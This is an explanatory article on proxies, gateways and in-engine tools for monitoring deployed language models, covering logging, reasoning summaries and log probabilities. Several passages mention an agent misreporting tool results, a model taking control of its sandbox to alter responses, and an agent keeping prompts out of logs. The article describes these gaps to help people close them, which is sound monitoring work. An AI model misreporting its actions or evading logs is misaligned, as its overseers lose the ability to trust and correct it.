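# Monitoring and intervention proxies for deployed large language models

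## What sits between an application and a model

A proxy for a large language model is a server that sits between an application and the model it uses. The application, which might be a chatbot, a coding assistant or a company's document search, sends its request to the proxy. The proxy forwards the request to the model, then returns the model's response to the application. Since every message between them passes through the proxy, it can log, change or block any of them. Developers use proxies to find bugs and track costs, but proxies are also useful for safety. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring its behaviour during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. A proxy can do some of the monitoring, and an investigation often has to start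 with its log.

A proxy handles only messages. The computation that turns a request into a response happens in a serving engine, the software that runs a model for many requests at once. A tool that reads or alters that computation has to run inside the engine, and only the engine's operator can install it there.

### One request, there and back

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* follows a single request through vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, using the code as it stood in August 2025. In the example, an application asks a model to continue the phrase "The capital of France is" with at most 50 tokens, the units of text (often words or parts of words) that a language model reads and writes.

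To use a proxy, the developer gives the application the proxy's address instead of the model server's. The proxy records each request and passes it on to the model server. There, a web server converts the request's text into token numbers, gives the request an ID and picks an engine to run it. If several copies of the engine are running, vLLM picks the least busy, counting each waiting request as four running ones. The request then joins a queue. The engine repeatedly selects requests to run, runs the model, adds the new token to each request, and checks whether any request has finished.

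A request finishes when it reaches its length limit, when the model produces a token that marks the end of its text, or when the text contains a "stop string" that the application specified. vLLM removes the stop string before it replies, so the text a proxy receives can differ slightly from what the model generated. The web server adds the reason for stopping, the token counts and any log probabilities (explained below) the application requested to the response, which then travels back through the proxy.

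Long answers take time, so many applications request streaming, in which the server sends the response in small pieces as the model generates it. The pieces need not match tokens. In the examples in Anthropic's developer documentation, *Streaming messages*, one piece is "ello frien" and another contains nine whole words. Tool calls, which are the model's requests for the application to run a search or a command, also arrive in fragments, such as `{"location": "San Fra`. To check a tool call, a proxy has to collect the fragments until the call is complete.

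### How a model generates text

Inside the engine, the model turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds the results of both steps to a running total called the residual stream. The vectors computed along the way are the model's activations. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists the residual stream, attention patterns and the small networks' outputs among the points where a tool might read them.

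After the last layer, the engine takes the vector at the final position and computes from it one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the application can set. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, "Paris", "a" and "Lyon", with logits 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At 0.5 they would be 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, because lowering the temperature makes the most likely token more likely. The engine then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. The log probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, so "Paris" at a temperature of 1 has a log probability of about −0.14.

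The token that the engine drew joins the context, and the model runs again to produce the next one. The first run covers the whole prompt at once. Each later run covers only the newest token, because the engine keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache. (Engineers call that first run "prefill". The same word also means text that somebody supplies as the beginning of the model's own response, which is a different matter.)

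Once the engine has drawn "Paris", the text is the same whether the token had a probability of 98% or 40%. Unless somebody records the probabilities when they arise, the log will show which token was drawn but not how likely the alternatives were.

### Many users at once

To produce a token, the engine must read all of the model's weights from memory. Gordic explains that this takes so long that a step computing ten tokens can take about as long as a step computing one. Engines therefore run many users' requests together. If the batch were fixed, all of them would wait for the slowest. Hugging Face's *Continuous batching architecture* describes the usual remedy, in which the scheduler removes finished requests after every generation step and replaces them with waiting ones.

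Batching changes only how long a proxy waits, since the proxy still gets one response for each request it sends. Inside the engine, the tokens of different requests are merged into one table with a row for each token, as Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) describe in *OrigaMI*, a system for running tools there. Such a tool has to work out which rows belong to which request. *vLLM-Lens* (2026), a plug-in for vLLM, does this using the engine's list of where each request's tokens begin. A mistake here would attribute one user's activations to another, and it could not be detected from the activations alone.

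### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, also called the chain of thought, before they answer. They generate it token by token, like the rest of their output. The programmer Armin Ronacher illustrates this in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) with GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The model generates a special marker token, then its reasoning, then another marker, then the answer. A parser on the server uses the markers to send the reasoning and the answer into separate streams.

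The operator of a downloadable model can read all of its reasoning, but companies that host closed models mostly withhold it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in a version written for GPT-5.5, states that the company does not expose the raw reasoning. OpenAI charges for the reasoning tokens, reports how many there were, and offers a summary on request. One sample response lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. A proxy would have recorded the text of the other 162 tokens, but only the token count and perhaps a summary for the reasoning. Anthropic likewise lets a developer choose between a summary and no reasoning text.

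### Three positions for a monitoring tool

A tool outside the provider works on the messages between the application and the model. Anybody who controls the application's network settings can install one, and it works with both closed and open models. It can rewrite a prompt, remove a tool from the list the application offers, or hold back a response. It can change the model's behavior only by sending different text or settings.

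A tool inside the serving engine can read activations and logits and change them before the model has finished computing. Changing activations to shift what the model writes is called steering. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 methods and describe ten representative ones. Three only read the model's state, and seven alter it, some only when a condition holds. Outsiders can't do any of this with a closed model, so in practice these methods are for people who run downloadable models on their own machines. Even they need extra software, because an unmodified engine falls well short of what the methods require. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *vLLM Hook v1* that vLLM does not support reading or modifying important internal states, while Yu and colleagues say it has limited mechanisms for extracting them.

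The provider of a closed model has access to both the messages and the model's internal computation, and Google DeepMind has used both in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, small classifiers that detect a property from the model's activations, in this case whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Probes add little computation because the model produces the activations anyway. They are less robust than a language model that reads the conversation, so the team used the probe for clear cases and a language model for doubtful ones. In the team's tests, this combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while using that model less than 10% of the time. A customer of Gemini has no access to the activations, so it could build only the part that reads text. A company that runs a downloadable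 model behind its own proxy can build both parts.

| Position | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the provider | Requests, responses, tool calls and token counts; log probabilities and reasoning summaries where the provider returns them | Prompts, settings and tool lists on the way in; text and tool calls on the way out |
| Inside the serving engine | Tokens, including written reasoning; logits; activations | Activations and logits, and through them the next token |
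| At the provider | All of the above, for every customer | All of the above |

### Four tools

The simplest tool is a debugging proxy on a developer's own computer. In *Fuck You, Show Me The Prompt*, Husain (2024) inspected what popular programming libraries sent to the model using mitmproxy, a free program that intercepts encrypted web traffic once the user has installed its certificate. A short example program for one library, Guidance, made seven calls to OpenAI to produce a plan for reading more books. Five of the calls each requested one idea, and the ideas were mostly the same. A feature of another library, LangChain, made four calls to solve a puzzle about two jugs of water, and one of the prompts had a spelling mistake. The models in these examples are out of date, but the method still works and needs no access to the library's source code.

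A gateway is a proxy that many applications share. Langfuse's *What is an AI gateway?* lists the features gateways usually add: one request format for many providers, a switch to another provider when one fails, budgets for each team, central storage of access keys, and filters. LiteLLM, a common choice for companies that want to run their own gateway, can call more than 100 model interfaces. Langfuse cautions that gateway logs "stop at the request boundary", so they record what an application sent and what it cost, but not why the application sent it. Langfuse sells software that records the application's side, so it benefits from making this point, but the point is sound. If a program looks up five documents and puts two of them into the prompt, the gateway has no record of the other three.

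Researchers who test AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task by calling tools, need a proxy that stays reliable even if the agent misbehaves. UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* documents a bridge in Inspect, the institute's software for running such tests. The bridge places a small proxy inside the sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the agent runs. The agent sends its model calls to this proxy as if it were OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the proxy relays them to Inspect outside the sandbox, where the access keys stay. Inspect records every call. It can also rewrite requests and review a tool call before the agent receives it. Some rewriting happens by default. For example, the bridge drops the agent's temperature and length limit because the agent's developers chose them for a model that may not be the one under test. A researcher who wants to test the agent under its usual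 settings has to switch this off.

The fourth tool works inside the engine. vLLM Hook, which a team at IBM maintains, is a plug-in that takes a configuration file naming the layers or attention heads of interest. Its "passive" mode saves the activations without changing the model's output, and its "active" mode changes the activations. In one demonstration, Ko and colleagues use a probe to estimate, before an agent acts, the chance that its next step follows an instruction hidden in a tool's result.

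People who build or rely on these tools need to know both what a tool can observe and what its observations are evidence of, because even an exact record may not show what happened. The Inspect bridge captures every model call in full, but the agent assembles the conversation history in each call, including the results of any tools it ran, and UK AISI warns that the agent can misreport those results. A log line reading "all tests passed" is strong evidence that the agent sent those words to the model, but much weaker evidence that the tests passed. Similarly, an engine plug-in can copy an activation vector exactly, and a probe can give it a high score for deception, but whether that score shows the model was deceiving anyone depends on what the probe learned to detect.

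## Routing traffic through a proxy and keeping a complete log

A proxy can log only the traffic that reaches it. A developer can route traffic through the proxy by changing the address the application sends its model requests to, or by keeping the address and intercepting the outgoing encrypted traffic.

### Two ways to insert a proxy

Most client libraries and coding agents have a setting for the base address, the first part of the web address they send every request to. OpenAI's library takes it as a parameter, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads it from an environment variable. To use UK AISI's Inspect bridge, the researcher changes this setting to point the agent at port 13131 inside its sandbox, where the bridge's small proxy is listening.

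With this method, the application is configured to connect to the proxy, which opens a second connection to the provider, so nobody has to tamper with certificates. The provider's access key can be stored only on the proxy, and each application can be given its own key so that the log shows which one sent each request. The log will be incomplete if a script still uses the provider's usual address, because its calls will bypass the proxy.

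Interception works on applications whose address nobody has changed. The developer tells the computer, or a single program, to send its web traffic through a proxy. An ordinary web proxy would learn little from this, because it passes encrypted data back and forth without being able to read it. The program mitmproxy gets around the encryption by posing as the provider to the application and as the application to the provider:

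1. The application asks the proxy to connect it to the provider.
2. The proxy connects to the provider and reads the provider's certificate, the file that proves a server's identity.
3. The proxy forges a certificate for the same name and signs it with its own certificate authority.
4. The application checks the signature. It accepts the forgery only if somebody has already told it to trust that authority.
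5. The application encrypts its request for the proxy, which decrypts it, records it, and encrypts it again for the provider.

Husain intercepted only one Python program's traffic by setting three environment variables, one for the proxy's address and two for the location of the certificate file. The log then contains that program's calls to every provider.

Some applications prevent interception through "certificate pinning", which mitmproxy's *About Certificates* describes as refusing mitmproxy's certificates even on a machine that trusts them. The operator then has to patch the application or exempt those addresses from interception, and exempted traffic never reaches the log. Interception is also a security risk, because anyone who steals the certificate authority's private key can impersonate any website to a machine that trusts that authority. A tutorial on sharats.me that runs mitmproxy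 alongside a small web application strongly advises against doing so in production. Interception is best for debugging or for finding out what an unfamiliar program sends, while changing the base address is safer for a permanent log.

### Logging a stream

A proxy can log a streamed response without delaying it by forwarding each chunk as it arrives and adding a copy to a record. Waiting for the whole response would be simpler, but the user would see nothing until the end. MockServer's *Class StreamingBody* documents the first design in a tool for testing web services, which keeps the copied chunks in a buffer with a maximum size. The limit protects the server's memory, but the log can end up with only the beginning of a long response that the application received in full. Each log entry should therefore record whether the response hit the limit.

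Assembling the second copy takes six steps.

1. Decompress the data, if the provider compressed it. The Inspect bridge asks providers only for compression formats that it can decode.
2. Cut the data into events. Network chunks can end anywhere, including in the middle of a word. An example script that Debian distributes with mitmproxy warns about one chunk ending in "foo" and the next starting with "bar", which would hide "foobar" from a search. The proxy has to hold back any remainder until the rest of the event arrives.
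3. Stamp each event with its time of arrival. According to OpenAI's *Streaming events*, every chunk of a response carries the same creation time, so only the proxy's own clock can reveal a pause.
4. Add each fragment to the right part of the message. Anthropic numbers the blocks of a response, and OpenAI numbers the tool calls. In OpenAI's format a fragment may lack the tool's name and identifier, so the number is what ties the fragments together.
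5. When a tool call is complete, parse its arguments, but keep the original string too. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* describes a mode that skips validation and can deliver invalid or incomplete JSON (the text format for structured data that these interfaces use). OpenAI also warns that its models sometimes generate invalid JSON. A log that stored only successfully parsed arguments would lose the malformed calls, which are often the ones somebody needs to investigate.
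6. Record how the stream ended. A complete Anthropic stream finishes with a `message_stop` event, and OpenAI's finishes with the marker `[DONE]`.

The last step matters because the status code arrives before the rest of the response. Anthropic notes that an error can appear in the middle of a stream. During heavy use, for example, the server may send an "overloaded" error, which would have status code 529 in a non-streaming response. A logger that checks only the status code would count the broken response as a success.

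Token counts can also go missing. OpenAI sends a stream's token counts only if the request includes an option for them. They arrive in an extra chunk at the end, so they may be lost if the stream is interrupted. A proxy can add the option to every request, but it should then remove the extra chunk before forwarding the stream to an application that did not request it. The chunk's list of answers is empty, so an application that always reads the first answer could crash.

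Sometimes the application disconnects before the response is complete, perhaps because the user closed a window. The proxy can then cancel the request and save a partial record, or keep reading the response and pay for text the user will not see. In both cases, the log should distinguish what the provider sent from what the proxy delivered.

The log needs a separate entry for each retry attempt, with a shared identifier to connect them. Some retries happen without the developer's knowledge. Husain asked a library called Guardrails to suggest a pet and a name for it in JSON. The model's reply broke off after "Buddy", and the library sent a second request asking the model to repair its output, so two calls passed through the proxy for one question. Recovering an interrupted response can also take two calls. For Claude 4.6 and later, Anthropic tells developers to send a new message that quotes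 the partial response and asks the model to continue, which splits the complete answer across two log entries. Half-finished tool calls and reasoning blocks cannot be continued this way.

The proxy often can't group related calls by itself. Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry* describes one solution for the company's hosted gateway, in which the application sends a trace identifier with each request and the gateway attaches its records to that trace.

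### What a log entry should contain

OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes each model call as a span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and named fields. Every span must include the type of operation and the provider. Other fields are required when they apply, such as the requested model, the random seed, the conversation's identifier and the type of any error. The conventions recommend recording the sampling settings, the model that actually answered, the reason it stopped and the token counts. Messages, system instructions and tool definitions are opt-in. The project's list of field names, *Gen AI*, also includes whether the request used streaming, how long the first chunk took and how many output tokens were used for reasoning.

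An example in Anthropic's documentation shows how a stream turns into such an entry. An application offers a model a tool called `get_weather` and asks about the weather in San Francisco. The response arrives as 27 events. Thirteen carry pieces of a sentence, and six carry pieces of the tool's arguments. The first argument piece is empty, and the other five are `{"location":`, ` "San`, ` Francisc`, `o,`, and ` CA"}`. The proxy joins them, parses the result, and writes the following entry.

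| Field | Value | Where the proxy gets it |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `chat` | Type of request |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | `anthropic` | Address the proxy forwarded to |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | `claude-opus-5` | Request |
| `gen_ai.request.stream` | true | Request |
| `gen_ai.request.max_tokens` | 1024 | Request |
| `gen_ai.request.temperature` | Not set | Request |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | "What is the weather like in San Francisco?" | Request |
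| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | `get_weather`, which requires a location | Request |
| `gen_ai.response.id` | `msg_014p7gG3wDgGV9EUtLvnow3U` | First event |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | `claude-opus-5` | First event |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | "Okay, let's check the weather for San Francisco, CA:" followed by a call to `get_weather` with `{"location": "San Francisco, CA"}` and the identifier `toolu_01T1x1fJ34qAmk2tNTrN7Up6` | 19 fragments and the event that opens the tool call |
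| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | `tool_use` | Second-to-last event |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 472 | First event |
| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 89 | Second-to-last event |
| `gen_ai.response.time_to_first_chunk` | Measured in seconds | Proxy's clock |
| Ending (own field) | Complete | Arrival of `message_stop` |
| Attempt (own field) | 1 | Proxy's count |
| Raw data (own field) | The request, and 27 events with arrival times | Copy of the traffic |

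The first event also reports 2 output tokens. This is a running count that the 89 near the end replaces, so a logger that added the two would wrongly record 91. The input count can change too. In another of Anthropic's examples, where the model searches the web, it rises from 2,679 tokens in the first event to 10,682 at the end.

Only the raw data row shows that the request set the `tool_choice` option to `any`, which forces the model to call a tool. OpenTelemetry's list has no field for that option, so somebody who read only the named fields might conclude that the model called the weather tool without being required to call one. The entry also doesn't include the tool's result, because the application runs the tool and puts the result in its next request. The proxy can find it there by the tool call's identifier.

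The conventions are unfinished. In the April 2026 version, the section on recording streaming chunks contains only the word "TODO". The project has since moved the conventions to a separate repository, which had no official release as of August 21, 2026, according to TrueFoundry, a vendor. Names also vary by product. Cloudflare exports the provider as `gen_ai.model.provider` and the prompt as `gen_ai.prompt_json`. Neither is the current standard name, so a search for the standard names would miss both. It helps to store the version of the conventions with every log entry.

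### When the proxy changes what it records

A log entry can be accurate and still mislead if the proxy altered the request before passing it to the model. The Inspect bridge makes many such alterations, which UK AISI documents in detail. Besides the temperature and the length limit, the bridge by default drops the application's other sampling settings, its requests for log probabilities, and its reasoning settings, including how much the model should reason and whether to return a summary. It always forwards the system prompt, the tools, the tool choice, the response format, the stop strings and the seed. If an agent requests log probabilities under the default settings, the response won't include them, and someone who sees only the agent's side might blame the provider.

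The bridge may also change which model answers. For example, Claude Code makes background calls to a smaller model, and the bridge sends these to the model under test unless the researcher has mapped the smaller model's name to something else. A separate log field records the model name that the agent requested. Web search is off unless the researcher allows it. When the bridge withholds such a tool, it logs a warning so that a reader can tell whether the tool was unavailable or the model just didn't use it.

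The bridge may also give tool calls new identifiers, because some providers reuse one identifier for several calls. Mistral, for instance, sends "null" for every call to which the model gave no identifier. The bridge replaces the identifiers of the later calls so that the agent can match each result to its call. The log keeps the model's identifiers and has a second list for the agent's. If a researcher's own filter returned a copy of the response, the second list is empty even when the identifiers changed, so an empty list doesn't prove that the agent saw the model's originals.

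When an agent runs its own tools, the log has only the agent's report of the results. By default, any process in the sandbox can use the bridge, so a logged model call may not have come from the agent. A capable model might also gain full control of its sandbox and alter responses after they leave the bridge. For a reliable record of tool use, UK AISI recommends an agent built into Inspect. A researcher can also have Inspect run particular tools outside the sandbox, and Inspect then logs each call to them, including any it denied.

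The general remedy is to log each request and response both as the proxy received it and as the proxy sent it on. When the proxy changes nothing, one copy of each is enough. Comparing the received and sent versions also shows where the proxy rejected a tool call and the application saw only a replacement. It won't show whether the proxy falsified the log, because the proxy could falsify all four versions.

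### Finding the gaps

A log gives no sign of calls that never reached it, so the operator has to look for them elsewhere.

1. Compare the log's token totals with the provider's bill. When Snowflake, a data company that sells a gateway, first did this with its own records, nearly 50% of its spending was "dark". It also found a billing error and got a refund. The figure comes from a company with a product to sell, but the check is cheap and doesn't depend on the product.
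2. Keep the provider's access keys on the proxy alone, and block direct connections to the provider. A program that tries to bypass the proxy will then fail visibly.
3. Compare the log with the applications' own records. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* points out that VS Code Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code can all export records of their activity.
4. Check the conversation history inside each request. If it contains a reply that appears in no logged response, the reply came by another route or the application edited it. A tool result without a matching call is a similar clue.
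5. Look for requests that point to material stored elsewhere. OpenAI's Responses interface lets an application send the identifier of an earlier response in place of the conversation. The Inspect bridge refuses such requests. A link to an image or document has the same problem, since the file may change or disappear, and the bridge's sandbox version accepts only files included in the request.
6. Note which tools the provider runs. In Anthropic's web search example, the stream shows the search query and the title and address of a result, but the page's content is encrypted. The proxy can't tell what the model read.
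7. Count the entries that have no end marker, that hit the buffer's limit, or that lack token counts. Snowflake advises treating a missing count of cached tokens as unknown and not as zero.
8. Find out whether the logging system uses sampling, which means keeping only a fraction of records to save money. This works for measuring average speed, but an investigator needs the particular call that went wrong.
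9. List the addresses exempt from interception. Then send a request with a unique phrase from every application and search the log for it, and repeat this after software updates.

### Keeping the content or only the metadata

Prompts and responses can contain anything users type or applications look up. Snowflake mentions customer records, source code, and passwords or keys pasted by mistake. Operators therefore have to decide whether to store the full content or only metadata such as the model, token counts, duration and cost.

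Logging tools differ in whether they store prompts and responses by default. OpenTelemetry's conventions tell developers of logging software not to capture this content unless the user opts in, while Cloudflare's gateway stores it unless told otherwise. Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads*, from March 2026, introduced a setting that turns off content storage for a request but keeps the metadata. The application sends the setting as a header with each request, so a developer can easily apply it to requests known to be sensitive. This is less suitable for monitoring an agent that might misbehave, because if the agent can set its own headers, it could keep its prompts out of the log. Cloudflare also lists prompts and responses among the fields it exports to other monitoring systems, so an operator should also check what those systems receive.

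In its guide for administrators, Snowflake recommends turning logging on but leaving content capture off until a security and privacy review is complete. Anyone with monitoring access to the gateway can read the captured prompts, so the review has to cover who gets that access. Turning capture off later keeps new content out of the log but leaves the old content readable.

This advice makes sense for cost control, but it makes safety incidents harder to investigate. In the weather example, a log with only metadata would show 472 tokens in, 89 tokens out, and a response that ended in a tool call, but not which tool the model called or with what arguments. If the tool had deleted files, nobody could work out from the log which files or why. An operator can't recover content that the proxy never stored, so they have to decide what to store before an incident happens. For production use, OpenTelemetry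 recommends storing the content separately, with its own access rules, and keeping a reference to it in the log. An operator could then delete the content after a few weeks and keep the metadata for longer.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and deploy these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act does not explicitly require the logs to include full prompts and responses. A proxy's log would meet only part of the requirement, because the Act covers the whole system, and a hiring tool may rank or reject candidates in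 code that never calls a model.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They are now due to apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

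## What a hosted model's interface reveals about its internal state

Even a complete log of a hosted model's traffic contains only what the provider chose to return. A model computes thousands of numbers for every token, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google send customers very few of them. As of late 2026, customers can get some log probabilities, summaries of the model's reasoning, encrypted copies of that reasoning, and token counts. Providers tend to return less for newer models than for older ones.

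### Which models return log probabilities

According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, an application can request the log probability of each token in an answer, along with up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove this request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The September 3 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra does not provide log probabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on November 17, also reject "none", so log probabilities should be unavailable for them too.

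In the GPT-6 family, an operator can see token probabilities only while the model's reasoning is off, and a model may answer quite differently with it on. A smaller gap is that OpenAI's format lists probabilities for the tokens of a message or a refusal, but not for the arguments of a tool call, so a monitor can't use them to measure how close an agent came to running a different command. A user also reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that those two models returned an empty list whenever the request forced the answer into a fixed JSON format. The user wanted the probabilities as a confidence score for a classifier, where a fixed format is most useful.

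Anthropic does not offer log probabilities. Google introduced them on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but users have since reported problems getting them. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned them until the server began rejecting the requests. A follow-up in that thread says Gemini 2.5 stopped returning them too, which conflicts with J_Kvt's report. According to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, Google's newer Interactions API has no fields for them. These are forum posts, and Google could change its servers again, so a developer should send a test request to the exact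 model and interface before relying on log probabilities.

### What providers return in place of the reasoning

No setting returns a Claude model's raw reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned it in full, but Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. The `display` setting controls the summaries, and on Claude Opus 4.7 and newer models it defaults to `omitted`, which leaves the text of each reasoning block empty. An operator who wants the summaries has to request them, which delays the start of the answer.

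An empty reasoning block shows that the model reasoned. If there is no block, the model probably skipped reasoning because the request was simple, although Anthropic also silently turns reasoning off when an application changes the setting partway through a turn. A `redacted_thinking` block contains reasoning that Anthropic encrypted for safety reasons. Software that looks only for ordinary reasoning blocks will drop these blocks without warning.

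Some newer Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching. If the operator has requested summaries, these updates look exactly like summarized reasoning, so someone reading the log could mistake them for the model's private reasoning.

OpenAI may require customers to verify their organization before they can request reasoning summaries, and a requested summary may still be missing. According to a reply in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, the older o3 and o3-pro models were known to omit it, particularly when the request included tools. Google also makes summaries optional for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that a summary in the Interactions API can be empty because the model reasoned very little or because the reasoning has no text form.

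All three companies also send the reasoning in encrypted form. A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue after a tool call, but the application, not the provider, often stores the conversation. The provider therefore gives the application an encrypted copy to send back with the next request. Anthropic puts it in a field called `signature`, Google calls it a "thought signature", and OpenAI uses a field called `encrypted_content` when it isn't storing the conversation itself. A proxy can save these copies, but it can't read them or use them to verify anything, because only the provider can decrypt them.

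These sealed copies limit what a proxy can safely change. On Anthropic's newest models, altering the system prompt, the tools or a message before a reasoning block can make a request fail with an error. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI removes reasoning that follows inserted or edited content and gives the reason in the `input_transformations` field. If a proxy deletes a password from a tool result several turns after the model first read it, the model could lose all its reasoning from those turns. The proxy can avoid this by deleting the password the first time it forwards the result and repeating the deletion in every later request.

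### How summaries are made and what they lose

At Anthropic, a second model summarizes the reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. Anthropic charges for all the reasoning tokens, so the billed token count doesn't match the text the customer receives. Google can send partial summaries while the model is still working. OpenAI uses different summarizers for different models, some more concise than others.

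In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asks for the capital of France. The answer is "The capital of France is Paris," and the summary is about 75 words long. It is written in the first person ("I want to keep it brief") and mentions adding a hint of Parisian charm. Because the summary reads like a quotation from the model, a log should label it clearly as a summary. It would be a mistake to rely on its exact wording, for example by searching for a phrase the model might have used.

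Anthropic says that summarization preserves the key ideas, but gives no measurements of what is lost. A safety monitor may need a detail that isn't a key idea. For example, a coding agent might write 3,000 tokens of reasoning about a bug, including one sentence noting that the tests check only whether a file exists. A fair summary could be "The model located the bug, changed the code and ran the tests", which leaves out the sentence an investigator most needs.

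Customers can't measure this loss on a closed model because they can't compare the summary with the raw reasoning. They could get a rough estimate from an open-weight model, which they can download. Servers that follow OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* return the full reasoning by default. A researcher could have a second model summarize that reasoning, give a monitor either the original or the summary, and compare how much misbehavior the monitor catches with each. The result would be specific to that summarizer, and OpenAI's or Anthropic's might do better or worse.

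Asking a closed model to write out its reasoning in the answer is a poor substitute for seeing the reasoning itself. On several recent Claude models, Anthropic may refuse such a request and label the refusal `reasoning_extraction`. A proxy that adds "explain your reasoning" to every prompt could therefore cause refusals that the application would otherwise avoid. If the model complies, its explanation is new text, not a copy of the reasoning. Even the original reasoning may not show what produced the answer.

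### Token counts

Google and OpenAI both report the number of reasoning tokens separately, Google in a field called `thoughtsTokenCount`. Anthropic includes them in the output token count. These counts measure only the length of the model's reasoning, not its content, but they are useful for finding unusual requests. If an agent normally uses 400 reasoning tokens to rename a file and then uses 20,000, that call is probably worth inspecting.

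The reported figures can be misleading or missing. In OpenAI's "pro" mode, the total covers all the work behind an answer. If an application raises the reasoning effort mid-conversation, OpenAI's responses still report the original setting, so the log will be wrong unless the proxy records the change. A user wrote in *Batch Prediction* that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned no reasoning count for batch jobs, although every response carried a thought signature, which showed that the model had reasoned.

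| Evidence | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini 2.5 and 3) | Open-weight model on the operator's own server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | Up to 20 per position, on models that accept reasoning effort "none" and only at that setting | No | Varies by model and interface; users report losing them on Gemini 3 models | Yes, for as many tokens as the operator's software returns |
| Raw reasoning | No | No | No | Yes |
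| Reasoning summary | On request | On request for newer models; by default on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models that reason | On request | Only if the operator adds a summarizer |
| Encrypted reasoning | Yes, when OpenAI does not store the conversation | Yes | Yes, in some or all responses depending on the model and interface | Not needed |
| Reasoning token count | Separate | Part of the output count | Separate | The operator can count them |
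| All logits | No | No | No | With suitable software |
| Activations | No | No | No | With suitable software |

### How tools display log probabilities

Log probabilities are hard to read as raw numbers, so tools convert them. *every-other-token*, a small open-source program, reads the stream from OpenAI or Anthropic and shows the tokens in a terminal or browser. It uses log probabilities only for OpenAI. If ℓ is a token's log probability, the program calculates:

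p = exp(ℓ)

perplexity = exp(−ℓ) = 1 / p

The program calls a token's probability, p, the model's "confidence". The token's perplexity is 1/p, so a token with a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if the model had picked one of four equally likely options. Showing perplexity alongside p adds no information, but it makes unlikely tokens stand out more.

OpenAI's documentation has a sample response to "Hello!" that lists two candidates for each token. The sample is labeled GPT-6 Sol but has a timestamp from December 2023, so it shows the format, not how GPT-6 Sol behaves. Here are four of the nine tokens in "Hello! How can I assist you today?", with the conversions.

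| Token | Log probability | Probability | Perplexity | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | −0.317 | 72.8% | 1.37 | Hi (26.7%) |
| ! | −0.024 | 97.6% | 1.02 | there (2.3%) |
| can | −0.016 | 98.4% | 1.02 | may (1.6%) |
| assist | −0.046 | 95.5% | 1.05 | help (4.5%) |

The log probabilities of all nine tokens add up to −0.407, which means the whole sentence has a probability of 66.5%. Longer answers have much lower totals. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 98%, would have a total probability of only 1.8%. People therefore usually average the log probabilities before converting them, which here gives a perplexity of 1.05.

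A heat map colors each token by its probability, so a reader can quickly find where other tokens were also likely. *every-other-token* can also run a prompt many times and export the confidence at each position as a table. The table is harder to interpret because the twelfth token may be a name in one run and a comma in the next, so their average confidence describes neither. Stankovic's *LLMxRay* presents a similar tool for models on the user's own machine. It displays heat maps alongside reasoning, but only when the model's server provides them.

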